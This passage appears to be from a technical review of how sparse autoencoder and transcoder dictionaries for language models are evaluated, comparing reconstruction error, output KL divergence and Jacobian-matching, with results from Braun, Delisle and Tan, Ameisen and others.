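The formula for ḡ gives a reason to expect the failure across layers. Each layer has its own matrix G, so equal errors at two layers can have different effects.

### What the error consists of

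Activation error is also useful in practice because researchers can examine the error vector, x − x̂. This vector is in the same space as the activation, and its structure can indicate what the dictionary has missed, whereas KL divergence gives only one number per token.

Gao and colleagues had found that their scaling laws fitted much better with a constant term, an error that remains however wide the dictionary becomes. In their fit for GPT-4, this term is

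exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

which is about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. If the trend continued indefinitely, an SAE with 128 active directions would never explain more than about 82% of the variance. They had not expected a constant, since a sufficiently wide dictionary can reconstruct anything, and they suggested that part of the activation might be unstructured noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the source of this remainder. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these, one from the activation x to the error vector and one from x to the error's squared length, and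 tested both on the rest.

Both regressions worked surprisingly well. The headline result is that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Across dictionaries, the regressions explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variance of its squared norm.

A simple model explains why errors might be predictable. Suppose the error consists of features that the dictionary has not learned, and that these are perpendicular to each other and to the learned ones. The error is then the projection of x onto the missing directions. If each missing feature yᵢ is either off or on with a fixed strength sᵢ, the squared length of the error is the sum of sᵢ² over the active missing features. The vector a = Σ sᵢyᵢ predicts this sum perfectly, because each active missing feature adds sᵢ² to aᵀx.

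The regression also splits the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

where B is the fitted matrix, Bx is the linear error and r is the nonlinear error. (The regression also has a constant term, which the formula leaves out.) At the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries with the same L0 grew wider. Only the linear error shrank. At other layers the nonlinear share fell somewhat with width, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of features not yet learned, plus dense structure that no sparse dictionary would capture, while the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error by getting its directions and strengths slightly wrong.

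Several results support a real difference between the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of one dictionary's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its directions were about five percentage points less interpretable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that a larger share of that error was nonlinear. We would expect this if concentrating on one domain lets a dictionary learn features it would otherwise miss.

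The cause of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for better strengths, keeping the decoder and the number of active directions the same. This reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause.

Engels and colleagues measured how the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each affect the output at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by splicing in x̂ plus one part at a time. Restoring either part undid a share of the cross-entropy increase roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more than its share for the linear part. In this respect, squared distance gives both parts about the right weight. If the nonlinear error had been harmless noise, for example, activation error would greatly exaggerate what a dictionary fails to explain.

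This result is compatible with the thousandfold differences in sensitivity between single directions. Each part of the error is probably spread over many directions, and its effect then depends on their average sensitivity. The result suggests that real dictionary errors are less extreme than the two-direction example in the previous section, although it comes from a single layer of one model.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

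The most serious objection to judging dictionaries by explained variance is that a few enormous values, called massive activations, can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1). As the first section showed, an SAE can then score almost perfectly while reconstructing everything else badly.

The size of the effect follows from the split of the total FVU given there, in which w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that the error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so we can neglect it. The total FVU is then 1 − w₁ times the content FVU, which covers everything outside PC1, and so

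FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

In the nine models they measured, this formula was accurate to within 0.2%.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so out of every 100,000 units of variance, 99,888 lie along PC1 and 112 lie elsewhere. The SAEs left 37 units unexplained, nearly all of them outside PC1. That is 0.037% of the total variance but 37/112 = 33% of the variance outside PC1. The formula gives a ratio of 1/0.00112 ≈ 893, and the measured ratio was 891.5.

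The reported score barely separates the trained SAEs from a trivial baseline. A reconstruction that copied the activation's component along PC1 and used the mean in every other direction would explain 99.888% of the variance. The trained SAEs explained 99.963%, so everything they captured outside PC1 added less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Massive activations also expose a limit of reconstruction as a way to identify features. Suppose an activation is a multiple a of the unit vector v along PC1. A dictionary can use v itself, or it can use two unit vectors that lean away from v in opposite directions:

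d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

where u is perpendicular to v. With a strength of a/(2 cos θ) for each, the sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. This works for any angle θ below 90° and any choice of u, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions.

SAEs with different random starting points do settle on different solutions. Delisle and Tan ranked the directions in each SAE by how much the loss rose when they removed one. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 6% of the top 50 had a close match in another SAE trained on the same data. In GPT-2, adding a small penalty on the strengths, which penalizes the leaning pairs more than v, raised the share with a close match from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. Output error cannot show which solution is right either, because all of them reconstruct the activation exactly and so leave the output unchanged.

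### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a repair that they call bypass. They subtract the mean μ from each activation, remove the component along PC1, and train the SAE on what is left. When they splice the reconstruction into the model, they add the removed component back:

x̂ = μ + SAE(x⊥) + (v₁ᵀ(x − μ)) v₁

where v₁ is the unit vector along PC1 and x⊥ is the part of x − μ perpendicular to it. The model still receives the massive activations, which later attention sublayers need, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them.

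The table shows the effect on SAEs with 64 active directions at the middle layers of six models. The cross-entropy columns give the increase from splicing, in nats per token.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass | Cross-entropy increase | Cross-entropy increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
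| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Qwen has the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest content FVU. It also gains the most from the repair, which reduces its content error by 34% and its cross-entropy increase by 44%. The cross-entropy figures come from one SAE of each kind per model, so the smaller differences are less certain.

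Bypass uses one extra number per token, the component along PC1, but that extra number explains little of Qwen's improvement. An SAE that used 63 active directions and the PC1 component kept 99.4% of the reduction in content error. In the three other models tested this way, the SAE kept between 68% and 80%.

In GPT-2, the content error fell by only 2%, but the cross-entropy increase fell by 8%, probably because the error fell most on the 1.4% of tokens with massive activations. On these tokens, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active directions for PC1. Freeing those directions for other uses reduced the squared error outside PC1 by 57% on these tokens and by 2% on ordinary ones. Errors on tokens with massive activations may affect predictions throughout a text because later tokens attend to them. Gao and colleagues found the same mismatch at the first position, where massive activations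 typically occur.

Content FVU is a better measure than total FVU in these models, but it does not make different models comparable. GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B have almost the same cross-entropy increase, although Gemma's total FVU is 15 times as high. Their content FVUs are much closer, at 14% and 22%. Pythia-70M, which is not in the table, has the lowest content FVU of the nine models (11%) but the second-highest cross-entropy increase (0.176).

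The repair also changes what the dictionary is meant to explain. Bypass copies the component along PC1 directly from the activation without describing it in terms of learned features, so explaining the whole activation would still require a separate account of that component.

### Where the problem is small

Many published dictionaries largely avoid the problem. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several public collections. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 98.8, but most of this came from a few extreme activations, which its developers had excluded from training. Removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with the largest norms reduced the ratio to about 1.03 at the layers tested.

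Normalization explains the low ratio for OpenAI's SAEs. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length one before training and before measuring the error, so a massive activation counted no more than any other. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 with this rescaling and 10.9 without it. Their power law relates output error to a form of MSE that massive activations hardly affect. Massive activations are also unlikely to have distorted the experiments by Engels and colleagues much, because they used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and left out the first 200 tokens of each text. Neither result supports using raw explained variance in a model like Qwen.

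The severity also depends on the layer and the token position. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds over 90% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3%. Doing the same in Qwen-2.5-7B barely helps, and the share remains 99.7%.

Researchers therefore have to choose a correction for each model, and different corrections can favor different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales the principal components to similar variances before training. On Qwen-2.5-7B, with 64 numbers per token in total, whitening reduced the content error by 39.4% and bypass reduced it by 37.6%. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, whereas bypass lowered it.

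Whitening is slightly better if only the content error counts, and much worse if errors along PC1 count too. Those errors can matter a great deal. When Delisle and Tan removed only the PC1 component from the 141 directions most closely aligned with PC1 in a Qwen dictionary, the model's loss rose by 6.1 nats. The effect of a small error along PC1 depends on what the later layers do with it, so it can't be determined from the activations alone.

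## The case for judging a dictionary by the model's output

The effect of an error depends on what the later layers do with it, so Braun and colleagues included those layers in the dictionary's training. Their experiments on GPT-2 small are the main evidence for judging a dictionary by the model's output, but they also show what can go wrong when the output is the only criterion.

### The argument from limited capacity

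In practice, a dictionary never seems to be complete. Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one direction with several more specific ones. If activations instead consisted of a small, fixed set of features, a local dictionary with enough directions would capture all of them, including every one that the network uses, and the choice of training loss would hardly matter.

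A dictionary of any practical size therefore has to leave something out. Training on squared error keeps the directions that capture the most variance, which are not necessarily the ones the network relies on. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if we need it to explain how the network behaves on text like its training data. They argue that a local dictionary may waste much of its capacity on other features. Olmo and colleagues argue that local training also neglects features with small activations but a strong influence on the output.

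In the earlier example with two directions, direction 1 had variance 100 and sensitivity 0.001, and direction 2 had variance 1 and sensitivity 1. If a dictionary has room for only one of them, training on squared error favors direction 1, and losing direction 2 adds 0.5 nats of KL divergence. Training on KL divergence favors direction 2, and losing direction 1 adds ½ × 0.001 × 100 = 0.05 nats.

One objection is that the cross-entropy increase was already a standard test of dictionaries, and that training on almost the same quantity spoils the test. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimize for that directly.

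This is convincing in part.

 

We want an explanation to preserve the model's predictions, so a dictionary that does this better is an improvement. But we also want the dictionary to describe the model's actual activations, and a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that. A fair comparison therefore also needs measures that aren't part of any of the training losses.

### Three losses

Braun and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE, with a ReLU encoder and decoder columns of length one, on three different losses. The model's own weights stayed fixed throughout. For a dictionary at layer l, the local loss is the usual one:

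L_local = ‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖z‖₁

Here φ is a sparsity setting λ divided by the dimension of the activation. The end-to-end loss replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the spliced model:

L_e2e = KL + φ‖z‖₁

No term in this loss compares x̂ with x. The reconstruction can be any vector that the later layers turn into the right predictions.

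The third loss adds the squared error at the later layers:

L_e2e+later = KL + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(N − l) × Σ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖²

The sum runs over the layers k after l, and N is the number of layers. The vector xₖ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂ₖ is the activation there when the model runs on the reconstruction. The loss still doesn't penalize the error at layer l itself, so the dictionary can drop parts of the activation that don't affect later layers. In the experiments, β was 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10, and the KL term had a weight of one half. The accompanying library, *e2e_sae*, can train on any combination of these terms.

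### One training step and its cost

A step of end-to-end training on GPT-2 small goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Keep its predictions and its activations at layer l and, for the third loss, at the later layers.
2. Splice in the dictionary's reconstructions at every position of layer l to get the new predictions and later activations.
3. Compute the loss and propagate its gradient backward through the later layers to x̂, and from there to the decoder and encoder.
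4. Update the encoder and decoder only.

Local training can stop the original model at layer l and needs no splicing. Its gradient with respect to x̂ is just 2(x̂ − x). For KL(p ‖ q), the gradient with respect to the spliced model's logits is q − p, so the gradient with respect to x̂ is

Jᵀ(q − p)

where J is the Jacobian of the later layers, now taken at x̂. (With several positions, the contributions from all later predictions add up.) If the later layers ignore a direction, this gradient has no component along it. That is how end-to-end training finds out what matters, at the cost of a backward pass through the rest of the model.

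The table gives the training times in hours on one A100 GPU.

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with later-layer terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | 12.40 | 12.50 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 11.33 | 11.40 |
| 10 | 5.32 | 10.20 | 10.33 |

End-to-end training took between 1.9 and 3.3 times as long, which the paper rounds to 2 to 3.5 times. The gap is widest at layer 2, where most of the model comes after the splice. The later-layer terms add only a few minutes because the spliced run computes those activations anyway. It takes less compute to train on squared error and add the KL divergence only for the last 5% of the tokens, as *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) did.

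### Fewer active directions for the same damage

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each dictionary started with 60 × 768 = 46,080 directions and trained on 400,000 web texts, or about 410 million tokens. Some directions die during training, so Braun and colleagues also counted the live ones, which activate at least once in 500,000 tokens. A given λ has a different effect in each loss, so they trained each type at many settings and then picked out dictionaries that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

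| Layer | Loss | L0 | Live directions | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41k | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22k | 0.020 |
| 2 | With later-layer terms | 36.2 | 18k | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26k | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22k | 0.144 |
| 6 | With later-layer terms | 36.8 | 15k | 0.125 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33k | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25k | 0.131 |
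| 10 | With later-layer terms | 70.2 | 25k | 0.144 |

(The published paper gives the layer 6 increases twice, and the two sets differ by 0.001.)

At layer 6, the local dictionary needed 2.5 times as many active directions per token as the end-to-end one. The dictionaries compared at the other layers are less closely matched in how much they damage the model's output. At layer 10, for example, the dictionary with later-layer terms did 18% more damage than the local one, which partly explains why it used fewer active directions.

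We can also compare how much the dictionaries raise the cross-entropy at a similar L0. At layer 6, for L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end types raised it less than 45% as much as the local type did. The gap was smaller at layer 10. A local dictionary there with 74.9 active directions raised the cross-entropy by 0.202, compared with 0.131 (65% of the local figure) for an end-to-end dictionary with 62.3 and 0.144 (71%) for one with later-layer terms and 70.2. We would expect a smaller gap late in the model, because Wang and colleagues found that the sensitivities were much more even at layer 11 than at layer 3.

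Doubling the number of training texts, or starting with 76,800 directions, barely improved the local dictionaries. Braun and colleagues had also tuned the shared design choices for the local type. They found the same end-to-end advantage on TinyStories-1M, a model with one million parameters trained on short, simple stories, although most of those runs compared only the local and the plain end-to-end loss. The advantage could be smaller over a newer local design. The local SAEs used a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the strengths, and Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs do less damage than such SAEs at the same L0.

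The difference in live directions is weaker evidence than the difference in L0. A higher learning rate reduces the number of live directions for all three losses, with little harm to performance up to a point, and the three losses produce gradients of very different sizes. At layer 6 the average gradient norm was 0.12 for the local dictionary, 0.59 for the end-to-end one and 3.27 with later-layer terms, and the dictionaries with larger gradients had fewer live directions. Some of the drop from 26,000 to 15,000 may therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from how many features the network uses.

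### Checks that the losses do not contain

A dictionary that preserves the output is of little use if people cannot understand its directions. Braun and colleagues tested about 200 directions from each dictionary with an automated method. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each direction from five texts that activate it strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used that explanation to predict how strongly the direction activates on other texts. Directions scored higher when these predictions were more accurate.

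At similar L0, the average scores of local dictionaries and dictionaries with later-layer terms differed by 0.03 or less at all three layers, and none of the differences was significant. Among dictionaries that did similar damage, those with later-layer terms scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. Since the advantage disappears at similar L0, it probably comes from using fewer directions at a time. The test used only strongly activating texts, so it gives little evidence about what a weak activation means.

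Braun and colleagues also tested subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer, for instance, "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains after splicing, on a scale from 0% (the whole residual stream ablated) to 100% (the original model), with 1,000 examples for each of four sentence types.

The results were inconclusive. Among the layer 6 dictionaries with similar cross-entropy increases, the local dictionary kept 79% of the preference when a relative clause stood between subject and verb, while the one with later-layer terms kept 96%. When a phrase such as "near the cars" stood between them, the local dictionary kept 96% and the other kept 79%. Doing less damage on average text evidently did not consistently improve performance on this task.

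### What the local dictionaries spent their directions on

If local dictionaries waste capacity, feature splitting may be one way they do it. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbor in the same dictionary. The average was 0.166 higher in the local dictionary than in the end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in the one trained with later-layer terms, so local directions are more tightly clustered. In one cluster, the local dictionary had separate directions for "by" in "led by", "stop by", "issued by" and "posted by", whereas the directions learned with later-layer terms responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

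However, the local dictionary was less detailed in at least one region, where most directions mark the start of a new document. It had two directions there, while the dictionary with later-layer terms had 48. Output training seems to move detail to where it matters for the model's predictions rather than simply remove it.

The clearest case of waste involves the first principal component at layer 10, which is almost exactly the direction of the massive activations at the first position of a text. The local dictionary had a cluster of 593 directions that point partly away from this component, while the dictionary with later-layer terms had two in the same region. This second dictionary reproduced the component well at the first position (correlation of 0.996) but badly at all others (0.262).

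To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component at every position after the first with its value from another text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, less than for any other of the first 30 principal components. At those positions, the local dictionary had accurately reproduced a component that the model hardly uses. But the 593 directions are less than 2% of the local dictionary's live directions, so this case explains little of the difference between the dictionaries.

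### The right output from the wrong activations

The plain end-to-end dictionaries had a low L0 but a much larger activation error, both at the splice and at every later layer. The spliced model may therefore have reached similar predictions through different internal computations, as in the earlier "Paris" example.

Part of the error is a difference in length between the reconstruction and the original activation. The table shows the average length of the reconstruction as a fraction of the original's, for positions after the first.

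| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With later-layer terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Each sublayer of GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so a shorter vector in the same direction has nearly the same immediate effect. The KL term therefore does little to prevent shrinking, and shrinking lowers the sparsity penalty. But it greatly increases squared error. A reconstruction with exactly the right direction and 0.31 of the right length has a squared error of 0.69² ≈ 48% of the activation's squared length.

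Shrinking isn't entirely harmless, though. Later sublayers add outputs of roughly normal size to the shortened vector, so at layer 6 their contributions would count about three times as much relative to what was already there. Length is also only part of the problem. When Braun and colleagues normalized the activations before comparing them, the explained variance of the end-to-end dictionaries rose a great deal, but the overall pattern remained. The end-to-end dictionaries also reconstructed the directions of the activations less accurately than the local dictionary did.

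### Different features from different seeds

Braun and colleagues found a more worrying result when they repeated the training with another random seed. For each direction in one dictionary, they looked for the most similar direction in the other. Two local dictionaries contained similar directions, and so did two dictionaries trained with later-layer terms. Two plain end-to-end dictionaries contained quite different directions, although they performed about equally well. We cannot tell from output error which of those two describes the features that the model uses, if either does.

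This freedom comes from directions that don't affect the later layers. Suppose the later layers respond only to a direction u of length one. A dictionary can then represent the feature by u or by u + w, where w is any vector perpendicular to u, with the same effect on the predictions. If two training runs learn u + w₁ and u + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the cosine similarity between the learned directions is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. The sparsity penalty somewhat discourages adding a w of length one, because decoder columns have length one and a column along u + w needs a strength √2 times as large for the same effect. Real later layers respond to many directions, but the low effective ranks in GPT-2 small suggest that many vectors could still be added with little effect on the predictions.

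Local dictionaries can depend on the seed too, as the SAEs that Delisle and Tan compared did. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the directions of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single direction in the other SAE. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 directions on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the strengths were more stable than TopK SAEs. Braun and colleagues used the ReLU design, so the stability of their local dictionaries may not extend to newer designs.

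The instability of local dictionaries may do less harm than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a direction reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most directions appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable directions damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their lower activation frequency. The unstable directions also spanned much the same subspace from one seed to the next, so the SAEs had mostly described one region of activation space in different ways. However, all five SAE designs in the study learn by reconstruction. Plain end-to-end training does not constrain two dictionaries to describe the same region, since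 vectors like w can point in any direction that has no effect on the later layers.

### What the later-layer terms repair

Adding the reconstruction error at later layers to the loss largely removed both faults. At layer 6, the resulting dictionary had almost the same error at later layers as the local dictionary, and its directions were similar across seeds. The similarity across seeds is the stronger evidence, because the loss directly penalizes error at later layers but not disagreement between seeds.

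The residual stream explains why the repair works. Because it is a running sum, the error at a later layer k is

x̂ₖ − xₖ = (x̂ − x) + Σ Δⱼ

where Δⱼ is the change that splicing causes in the output of an intermediate layer j. If those layers ignore an added vector w, their outputs don't change, and w is still present in full at layer k. The third loss then charges ‖w‖² at every later layer, although w has no effect on the predictions. Only what the later layers erase or overwrite escapes the charge.

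The third loss also brings back some of the pressure to reconstruct unused structure. If later layers ignore a component of the original activation but do not erase it, leaving it out causes an error at every later layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may encourage less important features, and they found its coefficients difficult to tune. With this loss, L0 at layer 6 rose from 27.5 to 36.8, though the damage to the predictions was slightly smaller. The weight β controls the strength of the pressure. The layer 10 dictionary that ignored the first principal component was trained with a β one-fiftieth as large as at the other two layers. A larger β might have forced it to reproduce that component.

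## The case for matching the computation as well as the output

The later-layer terms of Braun and colleagues make it harder for a dictionary to produce the right output through a different computation, but they only compare the model's states at each layer. On a third view, an explanation should also reproduce the steps the model takes from one state to the next, and researchers should test those steps directly.

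### The same results by different steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this property mechanistic faithfulness and illustrates it with sorting. Many algorithms sort a list, so you can't tell from a correctly sorted list which one a program used. A second program that also matched the first one's memory after every step would probably be using the same algorithm. Transcoders meet a similar condition because they have to predict the MLP's output at every layer. But Olah shows that, within a single layer, a transcoder can still compute that output differently from the MLP.

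The layer in the example computes absolute values, using two neurons for each entry of the input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p, until it made up about 5% of the training data. It has ones in its first three entries and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that activates on p and outputs p:

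p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The layer processes p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized something the layer has not. The sparsity penalty rewards this because reconstructing p takes three of the ordinary features but only one feature that memorizes p.

The activation error and the output error can both be zero on p, but the layer and the memorized feature respond differently when the input changes. For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorized feature reproduces p exactly. If the first entry of the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the first three entries of the layer's output become (1.1, 1, 1), but the memorized feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

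The layer and the transcoder thus have different Jacobians at p, although their outputs agree. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖² = E‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

The left side sums the squared differences over all entries. The right side averages over random vectors v whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and it takes much less computation to estimate. With this penalty, the memorized feature disappeared, though some ordinary features were slightly rotated. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models. When features share neurons, the Jacobian also contains small interference terms that an explanation should leave out.

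Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder and MLP Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder features that matched the MLP's Jacobian were mostly those whose encoder and decoder line up with a single MLP neuron. Such features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In those layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. The other features include many interpretable concepts, but they capture little of how the layer responds to small changes. Interference may explain part of the mismatch.

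### Replacing every MLP at once

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built what they call a replacement model by replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders and leaving the attention sublayers unchanged. They mainly used cross-layer transcoders, trained on the original model's activations to minimize the squared error at every layer plus a sparsity penalty.

In the replacement model, however, each transcoder reads a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers. Let h be an MLP's input in the original model and ĥ the corresponding input in the replacement model. For a transcoder that stands in for one MLP, the difference between the two outputs is

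TC(ĥ) − MLP(h) = [TC(h) − MLP(h)] + [TC(ĥ) − TC(h)]

Training reduces only the left bracket. The right bracket is the transcoder's response to the errors it receives, which depends on its Jacobian, and ordinary training doesn't constrain the Jacobian directly. Small differences in this response compound across layers. If each of 17 layers adds an error of length 1 in the same direction and stretches the errors it receives by 10%, the final error has length (1.1¹⁷ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 41, compared with 17 without the stretching.

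The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Larger dictionaries matched the original more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, which each replace a single MLP. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, the largest dictionary had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

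The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites the 50% figure for full replacement, without mentioning how the prompts were chosen. Accurate reconstruction also remains difficult in larger models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token, shared among 36 layers. The best design left 27.1% of the variance unexplained on average. A design with ten active features at every layer left over 40% unexplained at layers 15 to 19.

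Full replacement can work better than might be expected from the 50% figure, at least for images. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and compared the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts. They were qualitatively the same, though not identical. The paper measured the whole replacement model because small errors in each block can compound over the layers and the four passes that produce an image.

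### When the outputs match by construction

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by holding the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values and adding each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant. Its activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly. Both kinds of error are zero by construction, so we can't use them to tell whether the corrected model computes its outputs in the same way as the original.

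Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same change to the activations of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the changes differed mainly in direction at this stage. Over further layers, the directions gradually became less similar, while the sizes could diverge drastically. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but matched the direction and size of the changes somewhat less well. They suspect that the fixed normalization factors cause much of the divergence in size.

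A less demanding test went better. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence their circuit predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. The circuits are a fair guide to which features affect which others, but they are less reliable for effects many layers later.

### Shortcuts through the layers

Cross-layer transcoders match the original model's output more often than per-layer ones, but they may do so partly by skipping steps. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven features about Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1, making the circuit easier to read. But the per-layer version also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other across layers, which the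 cross-layer version lacked. If the original model does the same, the simpler circuit does not accurately describe how the model gets its answer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model that computes a Boolean function with a known circuit. The transcoders could replace the model's multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits and still reproduce the model's behavior.

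The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues helps to explain why. It depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a joined length of √2 ≈ 1.41, whereas two separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes a later result directly than when a second feature computes it from the intermediate one. Zhuo and colleagues' best dictionary fits this account. It averaged 13.8 active features at layer 3 but only 0.9 at the last layer, whose output came partly from earlier features.

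### Passing activations between the two models

Another approach is to train the replacement so that its layers can work with the original ones. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* to study how fine-tuning turns a base model into a reasoning model. At each layer, they replaced the reasoning model's MLP with the base model's and added a transcoder, which they call an adapter, to supply the difference.

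Their loss includes the KL divergence of the output, the normalized squared error at every layer and a sparsity penalty. It also includes two bridging losses. Let hₗ and ĥₗ be the residual streams after layer l in the original and replacement models, and let Oₗ and Rₗ be the remaining layers of each model. If p is the original's prediction, the bridging losses are

L_replacement→original = Σ KL(p ‖ Oₗ(ĥₗ))

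L_original→replacement = Σ KL(p ‖ Rₗ(hₗ))

with both sums running over the layers l. The top one gives the replacement's activations to the original's remaining layers, and the other does the reverse.

Suppose an early transcoder writes a feature with the wrong sign and a later one reads it with the wrong sign. The two mistakes cancel, so the replacement's output is correct. But both bridging losses would be high, because the original's later layers would compute the wrong output from ĥₗ, and the replacement's later layers would compute the wrong output from hₗ. For small errors, the top loss is about ½ Σ (ĥₗ − hₗ)ᵀGₗ(ĥₗ − hₗ), where Gₗ is the sensitivity matrix of the original's remaining layers. It therefore weights errors by their effect on the original computation, whereas the later-layer terms of Braun and colleagues weight all directions equally.

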